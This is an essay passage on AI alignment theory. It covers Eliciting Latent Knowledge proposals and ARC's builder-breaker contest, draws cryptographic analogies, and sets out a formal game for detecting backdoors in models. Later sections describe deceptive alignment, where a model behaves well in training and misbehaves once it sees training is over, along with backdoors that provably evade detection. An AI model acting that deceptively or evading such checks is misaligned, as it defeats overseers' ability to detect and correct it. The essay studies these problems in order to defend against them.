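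In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, again including Ward, propose changing how the data represent human judgments by recording most human statements as events. The data would contain "the engineer wrote that this snippet is correct", while "this snippet is correct" would be a separate hidden variable whose probability the model estimates. Developers could then ask about the code itself rather than the engineer's opinion of it.

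This gives the honest agent and the simulator different questions to answer, but the developers still can't check the hidden variable in hard cases. The proposal relies on the assumption that one underlying fact usually explains many people's statements more compactly than separate accounts of each person would. Bengio and colleagues say this should be validated by experiment. They also accept that their design only partly solves ELK, because a network may have beliefs it can't put into words.

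They argue that safety doesn't require a full solution, and they support this with a bound:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group with the same training loss, before training has favoured some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million (these numbers are also invented). Unlike Theorem 5.2, this would limit how often training goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a dangerous predictor has to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and few predictors would do that by accident. ARC's breaker would probably attack this step. A human simulator needs only one rule to give coordinated wrong answers about every well-hidden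 theft, so the bound is reassuring only if predictors with such rules are also rare.

### An attack on a whole class

The human simulator was already a good counterexample in 2021. Defining the class of strategies it defeats turned it into a theorem. ARC's breaker had to beat each proposal separately, whereas Theorem 5.2 applies to any strategy that meets its conditions, including ones nobody has proposed yet.

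Cryptography has negative results of the same kind. For example, if the key and the message alone determine the ciphertext, an encryption scheme can't hide whether somebody sent the same message twice with the same key. The proof doesn't need a hardness assumption because it describes an attack that takes almost no computation. Similarly, Theorem 5.2 doesn't need one because its proof describes the bad agent and shows that it passes every test in training.

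Cryptographers left the class by adding fresh randomness to each encryption, so that the same message gives a different ciphertext each time. They then used reductions to prove that particular randomised schemes are secure if some computational problem is hard. A builder can likewise use the impossibility theorem to rule out a class of strategies. But the theorem doesn't prove that any system is secure, and a strategy outside the class would still need its own positive argument.

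## What a failed search for attacks is worth

Suppose somebody proposes a training strategy that the impossibility theorem does not cover, and nobody can find a counterexample. Christiano doesn't expect theory to get much further than this. In *My research methodology*, he writes that at best he would have some convincing arguments, and people would have spent some years looking for a plausible failure story without finding one. He guesses there is a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that holds up this way. Experiments could still reveal unanticipated failures, or small differences between the real system and the theoretical one.

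Years of failed attacks should be more reassuring if the attackers are skilled, and less so if there are many flaws that none of them could ever find. The number of such flaws matters more the longer the attackers search.

### Counting the survivors

In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 proposals are sound and the other 900 have a flaw. An attacker who examines a flawed proposal has a 50% chance of finding the flaw. One attack on each proposal eliminates about 450 of the flawed ones, so a proposal that survives has an 18% chance of being sound (100 in 550). After five independent attacks on each, about 28 flawed proposals remain, and a survivor's chance of being sound rises to 78%.

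Now suppose that 20% of the flaws, or 180, are invisible to every attacker. They might depend on an idea that nobody has had, or lead to an outcome that nobody would recognise as a failure. Each round of attacks then halves only the other 720. After five rounds, about 22 of these remain along with all 180 invisible ones, so a survivor has only a 33% chance of being sound. Further rounds would never remove the 180, so that chance would never pass 36%.

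| Failed attacks | Chance the proposal is sound if every flaw is findable | Chance if 20% of flaws are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 16% |
| 2 | 31% | 22% |
| 5 | 78% | 33% |
| 10 | 99% | 36% |

In general, let s be the initial probability that a proposal is sound, d the chance that one attack finds a findable flaw, and b the share of flaws that nobody can find. After n failed attacks, the probability that the proposal is sound is

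s / (s + (1 − s) × (b + (1 − b) × (1 − d)^n)).

As n grows, the term with d approaches zero and b stays the same. The odds that the proposal is sound can therefore rise by a factor of at most 1/b, from 1:9 to 5:9 in the example. Raising the probability from 10% to 95% by searching alone would require b to be below about 0.6%. A failed search can't show that b is this low, because attackers who find nothing learn very little about what they are unable to find.

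The calculation also assumes that the attacks are independent. If five attackers would all find exactly the same flaws, their five failures count as one, and the chance of soundness is 18% instead of 78%. This is a realistic worry for a small research community with a shared style. As a very general strategy, ARC advises breakers to imagine that the model does whatever minimises its training loss. This is good advice, but people who all follow it will tend to overlook the same flaws.

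### What the prize contest measured

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) 2022 prize contest, which drew 197 entries, gives a rough idea of these quantities in practice. *Prizes for ELK proposals* announced that an entry could win a prize just by surviving the counterexamples already on ARC's list. Whenever ARC posted a new counterexample under the announcement, later entries had to deal with that one too. The top award of $50,000 was for an entry that ARC had not considered before and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break.

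The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. No prize in the whole contest exceeded $20,000, so nobody won the top award. Another 24 proposals received honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published counterexamples to families of proposals that covered about 90% of the 197 entries, including the families it listed as prizewinners. ARC did not announce that any entry had survived. But it didn't publish a verdict on each remaining entry, and some of its counterexamples need pessimistic assumptions, so the contest doesn't prove that every entry was unsound.

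About one in six entries for ARC's prizes (32 of 197) got past every counterexample that ARC had listed, and ARC then described new counterexamples to the families of proposals that won prizes. Surviving the known attacks was therefore weak evidence that a proposal worked. ARC also said that several entries contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples it had not seen before.

Some of the new counterexamples took a lot of imagination. In one proposal, the predictor hands part of its work to an AI that reasons with the human model of the world, in the hope that the predictor must describe the situation honestly to get useful work back. ARC's breaker imagines a predictor that instead describes a made-up world containing a computer that runs whatever calculation the predictor wants done. The other AI does the calculation to work out what happens next, and its picture of the world has almost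 no connection to reality. A group of capable people could easily miss a flaw like this.

The 197 entries also provide less evidence than 197 independent entries would. ARC had underestimated how similar they would be, and its results post covers roughly 177 of them in about 16 families. If one proposal in ten were sound and all were independent, the chance that all 177 would fail is less than one in 100 million. If the proposals in each family were instead either all sound or all unsound, the chance would be 0.9^16, or about 19%. The contest is therefore only mild evidence that a 10% starting probability is too high.

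### Poker over the telephone

Christiano's comparison with early cryptography offers some hope of doing better than counting failed attacks, because cryptographers later replaced their informal stories with definitions and proofs.

In *Mental Poker*, Shamir, Rivest and Adleman (1979) asked whether two people who don't trust each other can play a fair game of poker over the telephone. Each player must know their own cards but have no information about the other's. The two hands must not overlap, and all hands must be equally likely. At the end, each player must be able to check that the other did not cheat.

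They first proved that no method can do this. Suppose Alice and Bob are each dealt one card from a deck of three, and the messages they exchange leave some set of cards that Alice could be holding. If the set contains only one card, Bob can in principle work out that she holds it. If it contains all three, she might hold the same card as Bob. So it must contain exactly two, and the same argument gives two for Bob. Any two pairs chosen from three cards share a card, so both players might be dealt that card.

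Shamir and colleagues then presented a method that works. They left readers to resolve the contradiction, but hinted that a player could work out the other's hand only with an enormous amount of computation. The two results are compatible because the impossibility proof allows players unlimited computing power, and the method relies on that power being limited.

Bob and Alice agree on a large prime p and represent each card by a number x. To encrypt a card, a player raises x to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by p. The order in which the two players encrypt doesn't matter, because (x^A)^B equals (x^B)^A. The deal goes as follows:

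1. Bob encrypts all 52 cards with his key, shuffles them and sends them to Alice.
2. Alice picks five and returns them. Bob decrypts these, and they are his hand.
3. Alice picks five more, encrypts them again with her own key and sends them to Bob.
4. Bob removes his encryption and sends them back. Alice removes hers, and these five cards are her hand.

Michael Rabin suggested picturing each card in a box locked with Bob's padlock. Alice adds her own padlock to the boxes she wants to keep, and Bob can then remove his without seeing the cards inside.

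The paper's abstract calls this protocol "correct & complete". Lipton (2010) recalls in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* that he saw a problem as soon as he got the paper. Some remainders are squares and others are not. When divided by 11, for example, the squares of the numbers 1 to 10 leave only the remainders 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. The secret power must be odd for the players to decrypt reliably, and an odd power turns squares into squares and non-squares into non-squares. If the secret power is 3, the cards 4 and 5 become 9 and 4, which are squares, while 2 and 7 become 8 and 2, which are not.

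Anyone can quickly test whether a number is a square modulo a prime, so this property acts as a visible mark on the back of every encrypted card. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of the 52 cards are squares and that all four aces are among them. With an unmarked deck, each card Alice chooses has a 4 in 52 chance of being an ace, or about 8%. If she chooses only encrypted cards that are squares, the chance rises to 4 in 20, or 20%.

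Lipton wrote to Rivest, who replied by return mail with a fix. The fix stopped the dealer from deciding who got the aces, but the other player could still learn a few bits of information about the dealer's hand, which is enough to win at poker in the long run. Coppersmith's *Cheating at Mental Poker* describes two more ways to cheat if the players implement the scheme carelessly, one of which works when p − 1 has a small prime divisor.

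Shamir and colleagues correctly required that a player have no information about the other's cards, but the properties they demanded of the encryption did not guarantee this. They required that nobody be able to work out a key from a card and its encrypted form, or find two keys that make different cards look the same. Lipton's attack reveals information about the cards without doing either, so people could have spent decades looking for violations of these two properties without noticing the leak.

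### From the leak to a definition

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, two graduate students at Berkeley, dealt with the leak by changing the definition of security in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* (1982). The journal version, *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), credits Lipton with the observation about poker and gives a general reason for it. An encryption function can be hard to reverse and still reveal something about the message. A deterministic function always does, even if it reveals only whether the message encrypts to an even number.

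Their definition, semantic security, compares two guessing games. In the first, a message is drawn at random from a known distribution, and an adversary guesses some fact about it without seeing anything. If the message is "attack" on 90% of days, the adversary can always guess "attack" and be right 90% of the time. In the second game, the adversary chooses which fact to guess and also sees the ciphertext. The scheme is semantically secure if, for any distribution and any fact, no efficient adversary does noticeably better in the second game than in the first.

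The scheme they proved secure uses the same property that had leaked information about the cards. The receiver picks two large primes, keeps them secret, and publishes their product n and a number y that is not a square modulo either prime. To send a bit, the sender picks a random x and transmits x² modulo n for 0 or y × x² modulo n for 1. If n = 77 and y = 6, choosing x = 5 encrypts 0 as 25 and 1 as 73, while choosing x = 2 encrypts them as 4 and 24.

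A receiver who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can decrypt easily. Dividing 25 by 7 leaves 4, which is a square modulo 7, and dividing 73 by 7 leaves 3, which is not. An eavesdropper who doesn't know the factors has to decide whether a number is a square modulo n, which is the quadratic residuosity problem. Mathematicians had fast tests for squares modulo a prime, which is why the poker protocol leaked, but Goldwasser and Micali knew of none for a product of unknown primes.

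Their reduction shows that an eavesdropper can't avoid this problem. Suppose a program outputs 1 on 60% of encryptions of the message 000 and on 50% of encryptions of 110. Changing the first message into the second one bit at a time, from 000 to 100 to 110, lowers the output rate by 10 percentage points over two steps, so at least one step lowers it by 5 or more. Say it is the step from 000 to 100. We can then test whether an unknown number z is a square by building a ciphertext with z in the first position and ordinary encryptions of 0 in the other two. This ciphertext encrypts 000 if z is a square and 100 otherwise, so the program's output rate distinguishes the two cases. Multiplying z by random squares gives as many fresh encryptions of the same bit as the test needs.

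If an attacker can tell two l-bit messages apart with advantage e, the reduction turns that advantage into a difference of at least e/l on a single bit, so the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the message. Goldwasser and Micali also prove that a scheme that passes this two-message test is semantically secure.

The underlying assumption still rests on a failed search. Goldwasser and Micali acknowledge that complexity theory could not prove their problem hard, and they appeal to the enormous effort mathematicians had spent over the centuries on some problems in number theory. But the reduction makes all the work on quadratic residuosity relevant to their scheme, because every failed attempt to find a fast way to recognise squares modulo n counts as a failed attack on the scheme, even if it was made before the scheme existed.

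### How far the comparison goes

The poker episode supports Christiano's comparison fairly well. Shamir and colleagues acted as builders, Lipton found a counterexample, and Rivest's repair failed to stop all the leaks. The exchange then helped produce the definition of semantic security. Lipton writes that Goldwasser and Micali told him many years later how important his paper on cheating had been to their thinking about it.

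It took about three years to get from the protocol to the definition. For ELK, it took about four and a half, from December 2021 to the formal definition of honesty by Friedl and colleagues in June 2026. Christiano acknowledges that most of theoretical computer science moves past the informal stage quickly, but he attributes this partly to the field's growing reluctance to work on anything that is hard to formalise. He also points out that very few people take his approach to alignment, so four and a half years is not obviously a bad sign.

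The situations differ more in what the builders and breakers had to work with. Lipton could apply his attack to the actual protocol with a few lines of arithmetic. A breaker in ARC's game can't do this, because the predictor exists only as a description. Goldwasser and Micali also had a well-studied hard problem to use. ELK has no established equivalent, although ARC has proposed conjectures that might fill this role.

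In a reply to a commenter on *My research methodology*, Christiano describes a step beyond searching. Somebody who has tried for a while to find a failure story, he says, can begin to ask why such stories seem impossible and try to write an argument that there can't be one. Such an argument could rule out flaws that no attacker had thought of, which more failed attacks could not do. He considers such an argument a much more distant goal, and expects experiments to increasingly take over from theory along the way.

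### Assumptions that anyone can refute

If a reduction only exchanges one unproved claim for another, cryptographers need a way to tell whether the exchange was worthwhile. The cryptographer Naor proposed one in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), which classifies assumptions by how hard it would be to refute them through a public challenge if they were false.

Factoring shows what a good challenge looks like. A referee multiplies two large random primes and publishes the product. Anyone who finds the factors can post them, and the referee can check them by multiplying. For quadratic residuosity, a referee who knows the factors of n could publish 1,000 numbers, half of them squares modulo n, and ask contestants to label them. Someone who guesses will get about 500 right and almost never reach 600. In both cases, the referee can recognise a successful attack without understanding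 how it works.

Under Naor's criterion, a security proof is interesting if the system's own security requirement seems impossible to test efficiently in this way, but people can test the assumption behind the proof. Semantic security, taken literally, is such a requirement. Goldwasser and Micali allow the adversary to guess any fact about the message, including facts that no program can compute, so a referee might have no way to tell whether a guess was right. Their proof turns this into a question about squares whose answers a referee can mark automatically. Not all of cryptography met the standard in 2003, and Naor's most prominent open problem was to design an efficient block cipher, a basic tool for encrypting data in fixed-size chunks, with a good challenge of this kind.

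The claim that a training strategy will produce an honest reporter does badly by this standard, because the referee would have to know what the predictor knows. The contest run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was a public challenge, but it mainly rewarded new strategies, and ARC judged the entries itself. ARC warned entrants that the rules of the game were not fully precise, and afterwards acknowledged that it had made many fuzzy judgment calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

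Experiments could provide better evidence about parts of an alignment scheme than a failed search for attacks does, because they could refute claims about measurable quantities. Christiano expects most schemes to depend on some quantities that people have to measure, such as whether models can easily learn certain aspects of human preferences. It could also matter a great deal whether aligned training costs 1.01 times as much as ordinary training or 101 times as much. He would be "thrilled" if a scheme depended on clearly defined, measurable quantities. ARC similarly advised entrants who proposed a new penalty on bad reporters to have at least one concrete case with all the known difficulties, in which people could confirm that the penalty favoured the direct translator.

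A precise assumption also lets many systems benefit from one search. Suppose researchers have time for 500 attacks and 100 systems to examine. If the systems have nothing in common, each one gets five attacks, which brings it to 78% in the optimistic column of the table. If the security of all 100 reduces to the same problem, researchers can spend all 500 attacks on that problem. In ARC's game, a counterexample to one proposal joins the list that later proposals have to overcome, but a failure to break one proposal gives little evidence about the next.

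But systems that share an assumption also fail together. Lipton lists several assumptions that turned out to be wrong, including some about the hardness of knapsack problems (roughly, choosing items that add up to a given total) and an estimate of how much computation factoring would take, from the original paper on RSA, a widely used encryption method. A shared problem can have a solution nobody has thought of, so the invisible flaws don't disappear.

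A precise problem helps people recognise flaws they would otherwise miss. A mathematician with no interest in encryption can work on factoring, and nobody will overlook it if they succeed. In ARC's game, an attacker has to imagine a failure and persuade others that it counts as one. In a reduction, the people who write the security definition make this kind of judgment, and they can get it wrong.

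### When the definition is wrong

Alfred Menezes and Neal Koblitz, one of the two inventors of elliptic curve cryptography, have criticised cryptographers for trusting their proofs too much. Lipton wrote his post in response to their article *The Brave New World of Bodacious Assumptions in Cryptography*. He mostly disagrees with Koblitz but thinks he raises important issues. A system with a security proof can still fail if the proof contains a mistake, if the problem it assumes is hard is actually easy, or if somebody implements the system badly. Lipton thinks the main danger is that the definition of security leaves out some attacks. Designers did not at first foresee attacks that measure how long a computation takes, cause a device to make errors, or exploit how protocols interact.

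His most extreme example comes from a workshop in the summer of 1976. Gerry Popek, who was leading a large project to prove that the core of an operating system was secure, wrote a formula on the blackboard. If a certain function defined by the system satisfied the formula, the system could not leak information. Popek expected the proof to take two years because the function consisted of thousands of lines of code. Lipton proved on the spot that *every* function satisfies the formula. Proving it for Popek's function would therefore reveal nothing about the system, and Popek said that they would have to find another formula.

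A definition of honesty for AI models could be empty in the same way, and the builder–breaker game provides a quick check. If the human simulator counts as honest under a definition, that definition is useless for ELK. Friedl and colleagues' definition passes this check, because their simulator gives answers that it believes to be false.

Koblitz and Menezes's main case was an encryption protocol that Boldyreva, Gentry and two colleagues published in 2007 with a security proof. Two years later, other researchers broke it by solving a few equations. Lipton first explained this as a failure to allow for all attacks. The designers had supported their assumption with a proof about attackers who use only the basic operations of a mathematical group, and he thought the real attack had used more. One of the designers corrected him in the comments, explaining that the attack used only those operations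 and that the proof had contained an error. The designers had since corrected the assumption, the protocol and the proof.

This correction makes the case weaker evidence that the definition was wrong, but it supports another of Lipton's points. He argues that people come to trust a theorem when others check, teach and use it, and that many results in cryptography never get this attention. A mistake in a rarely read proof is another kind of flaw that a small group can miss.

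Cryptographers also replied to the wider criticism. Jonathan Katz wrote under Lipton's post that any cryptographer who cares about practice understands the limits of proofs as well as Koblitz does. He thought Koblitz treats these limits as a reason to consider proofs irrelevant, while cryptographers see a proof as an essential first step towards assuring security. Another commenter conceded that some papers contain mistakes and that some assumptions deserve more scepticism, but said researchers had proved and re-proved the central results as rigorously as in any other area of mathematics. This commenter also described the field's history as largely one of security against ever stronger attacks.

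Katz's position seems better. Critics could find the error in the 2007 protocol because its designers had written down exactly what they assumed and what they claimed to prove. When somebody discovers a new kind of attack, cryptographers can add it to the definition and test every later scheme against it. ARC's list of counterexamples grows similarly, but nobody can prove that a strategy is safe against everything on the list without first making it precise.

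Even a precise list might be incomplete. Lipton ends with the open problem of proving that a definition covers all possible attacks, and says he is unsure how anyone could do this.

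## A backdoor game in which both sides have theorems

ARC later applied the game format to a narrower problem, backdoors, and this time it wrote the definition first. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it misbehave on certain inputs, called triggers, while it behaves normally on nearly all others. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a 90% accurate model to screen filings for fraud. The model's developer knows how to get any filing approved with a tiny change, such as abbreviating the address differently, and sells these changes to tax evaders.

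Shafi Goldwasser and three other researchers showed in 2022 that finding a backdoor can be computationally infeasible even for a buyer who can inspect the whole model. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved a stronger result for a restricted class of deep networks. Honest and tampered models in this class, including their weights, have almost the same probability distribution, so no test of the weights can reliably tell them apart, however long it runs.

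*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives the defender an easier task. The defender receives the model and one input, and only has to decide whether the input is the trigger.

### The order of moves

The game uses functions that take a string of n bits and output 0 or 1. Both players know the class F of allowed functions, which could be all networks of a certain size, and a number ε that limits how much the attacker may change. The defender commits to a detection strategy, and the attacker knows what it is. Then:

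1. The attacker picks a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. The game draws the trigger, x*, at random from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and picks a backdoored function f* from F. This function is valid if it disagrees with f on x* but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input from D, or f* with x*.
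5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender sees a full description of the function it received and can sample random inputs from D with that function's outputs, but it never sees the other function. It wins if it accepts the original function or rejects the backdoored one, and also if the attacker's function was not valid. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. As in the guessing experiment for encryption, a coin flip wins half the time.

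The random trigger in step 2 makes defence possible. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and call either one the original, and nothing would distinguish the original from the backdoored function.

It also matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing x*. Suppose F contains, for each input, the function that outputs 1 on that input and 0 on all others. If the attacker saw x* first, it could remove a backdoor instead of adding one, by choosing as f the function that outputs 1 only on x*, and as f* the function that outputs 1 only on some other random input. These functions differ on just two inputs. Whether given f or f*, the defender would receive a function that outputs 1 on a single random input, along with an unrelated random input, so no strategy could do better than random guessing.

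### Detection with unlimited computation

How well a defender can do depends on how flexible F is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number d such that functions in F can label some set of d inputs in all 2^d possible ways. For example, if F is the set of all rules that output 1 for numbers above some cutoff and 0 for the rest, its VC dimension is 1. Rules in F can give a single number either label, but none can give the smaller of two numbers a 1 and the larger a 0.

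If computation is unlimited, the best confidence a defender can guarantee is max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)), where Θ hides a constant factor. The full proof gives explicit constants. Some attacker holds any given defender to at most max(1/2, 1 − (d − 1)ε/2), and some defender wins with probability at least max(1/2, 1 − 15dε) against every attacker. For a class with d = 1,000, this gives:

| Largest fraction of answers the attacker may change (ε) | Win rate some defender can guarantee | Win rate no defender can guarantee more than |
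|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |

The defender predicts the original function's answer on the given input, and rejects if the function it received gives a different answer. To make the prediction, it draws a batch of about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the received function's answers, and runs a learning algorithm on them. It repeats this with many fresh batches and takes a majority vote of the predictions.

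If d is 10 and ε is 1 in 100,000, each batch has 20,000 examples. If the function has a backdoor, a batch has at most a 20% chance of including an input whose answer the attacker changed. On a batch with no changed answers, the learning algorithm's average error is at most about 0.05%. Contaminated batches are therefore a minority, and with enough batches the defender wins at least 99.85% of the time. Bigger batches would make the predictions better but would also include more of the attacker's changes, so ε has to be small compared with 1/d.

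The 0.05% is an average over random inputs from D. It applies to the trigger only because the trigger is also a random input from D. An attacker who chose the trigger could pick one of the rare inputs on which the learning algorithm goes wrong.

The attacker's half of the proof uses d inputs that F can label in every possible way. The attacker labels nearly all of them at random and then flips the label of the trigger. A random labelling with one label flipped is still a random labelling, so the defender can't detect the flip.

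### Detection in polynomial time

The learning algorithm in this proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time strategy can reach any desired confidence, provided ε is below some inverse polynomial in n and 1/δ. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in it and, with high probability, find a rule whose error is as small as desired. Such an algorithm can replace the slow one in the vote, so every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

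The reverse is not true, at least if programs can consult a shared source of random answers. Take 2^n functions whose outputs are independent coin flips from this source. Nobody can efficiently learn one of them from examples, since the outputs seen so far contain no information about the rest. But any two disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* and the defender wins by accepting everything. The paper acknowledges that this example is contrived, and finding a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable remains an open problem.

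The negative result concerns the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. It assumes that two things exist: one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and indistinguishability obfuscation, the program-scrambling method that ARC used against one of the prize entries. Under these assumptions, no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than a coin flip, even if the attacker changes the answer on only one input.

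With unlimited computation, the same defender would almost always win. If each circuit takes a million bits to describe, the VC dimension is at most a million. With 100-bit inputs and one changed answer, 15dε is then less than 1 in 10^22. The circuit contains all the information the defender needs, but no efficient procedure can extract it.

The proof of the negative result is a reduction showing that an efficient defender that won noticeably more than half the time would break one of the two cryptographic tools. This reduction protects the attacker from the defender, whereas the one in the encryption example protected the honest users from an attacker.

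### A fast defence for decision trees

Christiano and colleagues found a defence for decision trees that is much faster than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, going left or right after each check, until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. The defence assumes that every n-bit string is equally likely under D, that no tree has more than s leaves, and that ε < δ²/s².

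The defender runs the tree it received on the input it received and counts how many different bits the tree checks along the way. If this number is k, it rejects when 2^−k ≤ δ/s and accepts otherwise. With 100 leaves and δ = 1%, the threshold is 1 in 10,000. The defender therefore rejects if the path checks 14 or more bits (2^14 is 16,384), and ε must be below 1 in 100 million. The proof goes as follows with these numbers:

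1. A leaf whose path checks k bits receives a fraction 2^−k of all inputs. Any leaf that would lead to a rejection therefore receives at most 1 input in 10,000. The original tree has at most 100 leaves, so a random input reaches such a leaf at most 1% of the time. The defender wrongly rejects the original tree no more often than that.
2. The trigger is also a random input to the original tree. With probability at least 99%, its path there checks at most 13 bits.
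3. Consider all inputs that match the trigger on every bit that either tree checks when it evaluates the trigger. They reach the same two leaves as the trigger, so the two trees disagree on all of them. If the paths check k and k* bits, these inputs make up at least 2^−(k + k*) of the total.
4. If the backdoored tree is valid, this fraction must be below 1 in 100 million, so k + k* is at least 27. Since k is at most 13, k* is at least 14, and the defender rejects.

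A small tree can single out a very rare input only by checking many bits, and the defender can see those checks. The defence needs no random examples and takes about as long as evaluating the tree once, so it would easily meet ARC's requirement that a safety measure be competitive.

The paper calls defences like this "mechanistic" because they examine how the function computes its answer instead of comparing answers on many inputs. The same idea is harder to apply elsewhere. Thomas Read found a formula with one altered input in which every gate receives every pattern of inputs at least one time in eight. A defender looking for rare patterns would miss the change, although rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals a rare pattern. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses backdoors in neural networks to test methods for detecting abnormal internal mechanisms.

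### The two games compared

The backdoor game supplies everything that the ELK game leaves to discussion:

| Component | ELK game | Backdoor game |
|---|---|---|
| Security definition | Three informal conditions for a bad answer | Telling f with a random input from f* with the trigger, with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Adversary class | Every consistent and physically possible world | Every choice of D, f and a valid f*, with a random trigger |
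| Hardness assumption | None | None for the defences described above; one-way functions and obfuscation for the negative result |
| Transformation | None | Turns an efficient learner into an efficient defender, and an efficient defender for circuits into an attack on the cryptography |
| Quantitative bound | None | With unlimited computation, a failure rate between (d − 1)ε/2 and 15dε, up to a maximum of 1/2 |

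Part of this precision comes from assuming away the hardest part of ELK. In the ELK game, the breaker has to argue that an answer is wrong and that the model knows it. In the backdoor game, an answer is bad if it differs from f's, whether or not f's answer is correct. If f were a human simulator, a perfect defender would accept its false answers about the diamond.

### Backdoors and deceptive models

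The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is interested in backdoors because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well during training because it recognises that it is in training, and behaves differently once the signs of training are gone. In ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, f* corresponds to the deceptive model and f to a reliably cooperative one. The trigger is an input that shows the deceptive model that training is over.

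Two parts of the analogy work well. Developers can run a monitor on each input as it arrives, so it makes sense to give the defender the input. It is also reasonable to assume that ε is small. The VC dimension of a neural network is roughly its number of parameters. Suppose developers train a network with a billion parameters on a billion examples. If the deceptive and cooperative models disagreed on one input in a million, they would disagree about 1,000 times during training, and training would tend to remove the deception. Any deception that survives should therefore be rarer than about 1/d. The proved defence beats a coin flip only when ε is below 1/(30d), which is somewhat lower, but the Alignment Research Center considers it reasonable to assume that ε is small enough.

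The random trigger is a more serious problem. In the game, the attacker must choose f without knowing the trigger, which is drawn from the same distribution D as every other input. A deceptive model would misbehave in situations that it reasons are different from training. The voting defence relies on the learning algorithm being accurate on typical inputs from D, and that accuracy isn't guaranteed on inputs selected for being unlike D. The SmartVault's planner creates a similar problem for human judgment.

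The game also has no training process. The attacker picks f*, whereas ordinary training produces a deceptive model without anyone intending it. This weakens the voting defence, which trains new models from scratch, because if training produced deception the first time, it may do so again. Other methods that replace a strange function with a more normal one could also fail. The Alignment Research Center worries that such methods may favour deceptive models. The paper's alternative defence samples a random function close to the one received and compares their answers. This avoids retraining from scratch but doesn't remove the worry.

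On the other hand, leaving out training deprives the defender of useful information. The attacker in the negative result relies on a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily detect the trigger. In a talk also called *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) suggested that developers look at the training data and watch the model during training to see when such behaviour appears. ARC has proposed a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation, and another in which the attacker must learn the original function from data. It has also suggested letting the attacker choose the trigger, as long as it meets a formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

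### Theorems about other attackers

Other researchers have proved results for games with different restrictions on the attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the input but not the distribution, the opposite of ARC's arrangement. Their defender computes a reliable answer without trusting the model on that input, instead of trying to detect the backdoor.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts modulo 1,000 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 3 + 4, the user picks a random number, such as 5, and uses the program to compute 3 + 5, which is 8, and 4 − 5, which is 999. The user then has the program add these two results, which gives 7. All three answers are right more than half the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result gives 7 almost every time. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar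 guarantees for models whose correct answers are close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial, among other cases. The method works for chosen triggers because the correct answers have a known structure, but nobody has identified such a structure in the honest answers to questions about a vault.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) also fixes the distribution and lets the attacker choose the inputs. It proves that a defence exists for tasks with bounded VC dimension, so the link between defence and VC dimension does not depend entirely on ARC's random trigger. But the defender trains its own model, which again raises the concern about repeating the original training.

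Another option is to require the trigger to be close to an ordinary input, as with the altered address in the tax filing. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, give an algorithm for training classifiers that rarely change their answer after a small change to the input, assuming the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. They also describe a 2026 model called testable sanitization, in which an algorithm receives a classifier that supposedly has this property and must either reject it or produce a similar one that does. These results would help against the tax evaders, but less against a deceptive model, which might respond to a large, obvious difference between training and deployment.

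*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) brings back the training process. In its setting, the attacker's secret rule for recognising triggers can influence training only through the labels of the training examples, so a training procedure that installs the rule has learned it from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule about as accurately as the attacker installed it. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either.

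Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was learnable, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded. When it was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) proves that if one-way functions exist, no efficient method can predict certain triggers, even from a model's internal activity. Kaneko's theorem limits the reach of such results, because it implies that an attacker who controls only the labels couldn't install those triggers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves related limits on filters that screen a language model's prompts, but describes the models in its main theorem as contrived and deliberately pathological.

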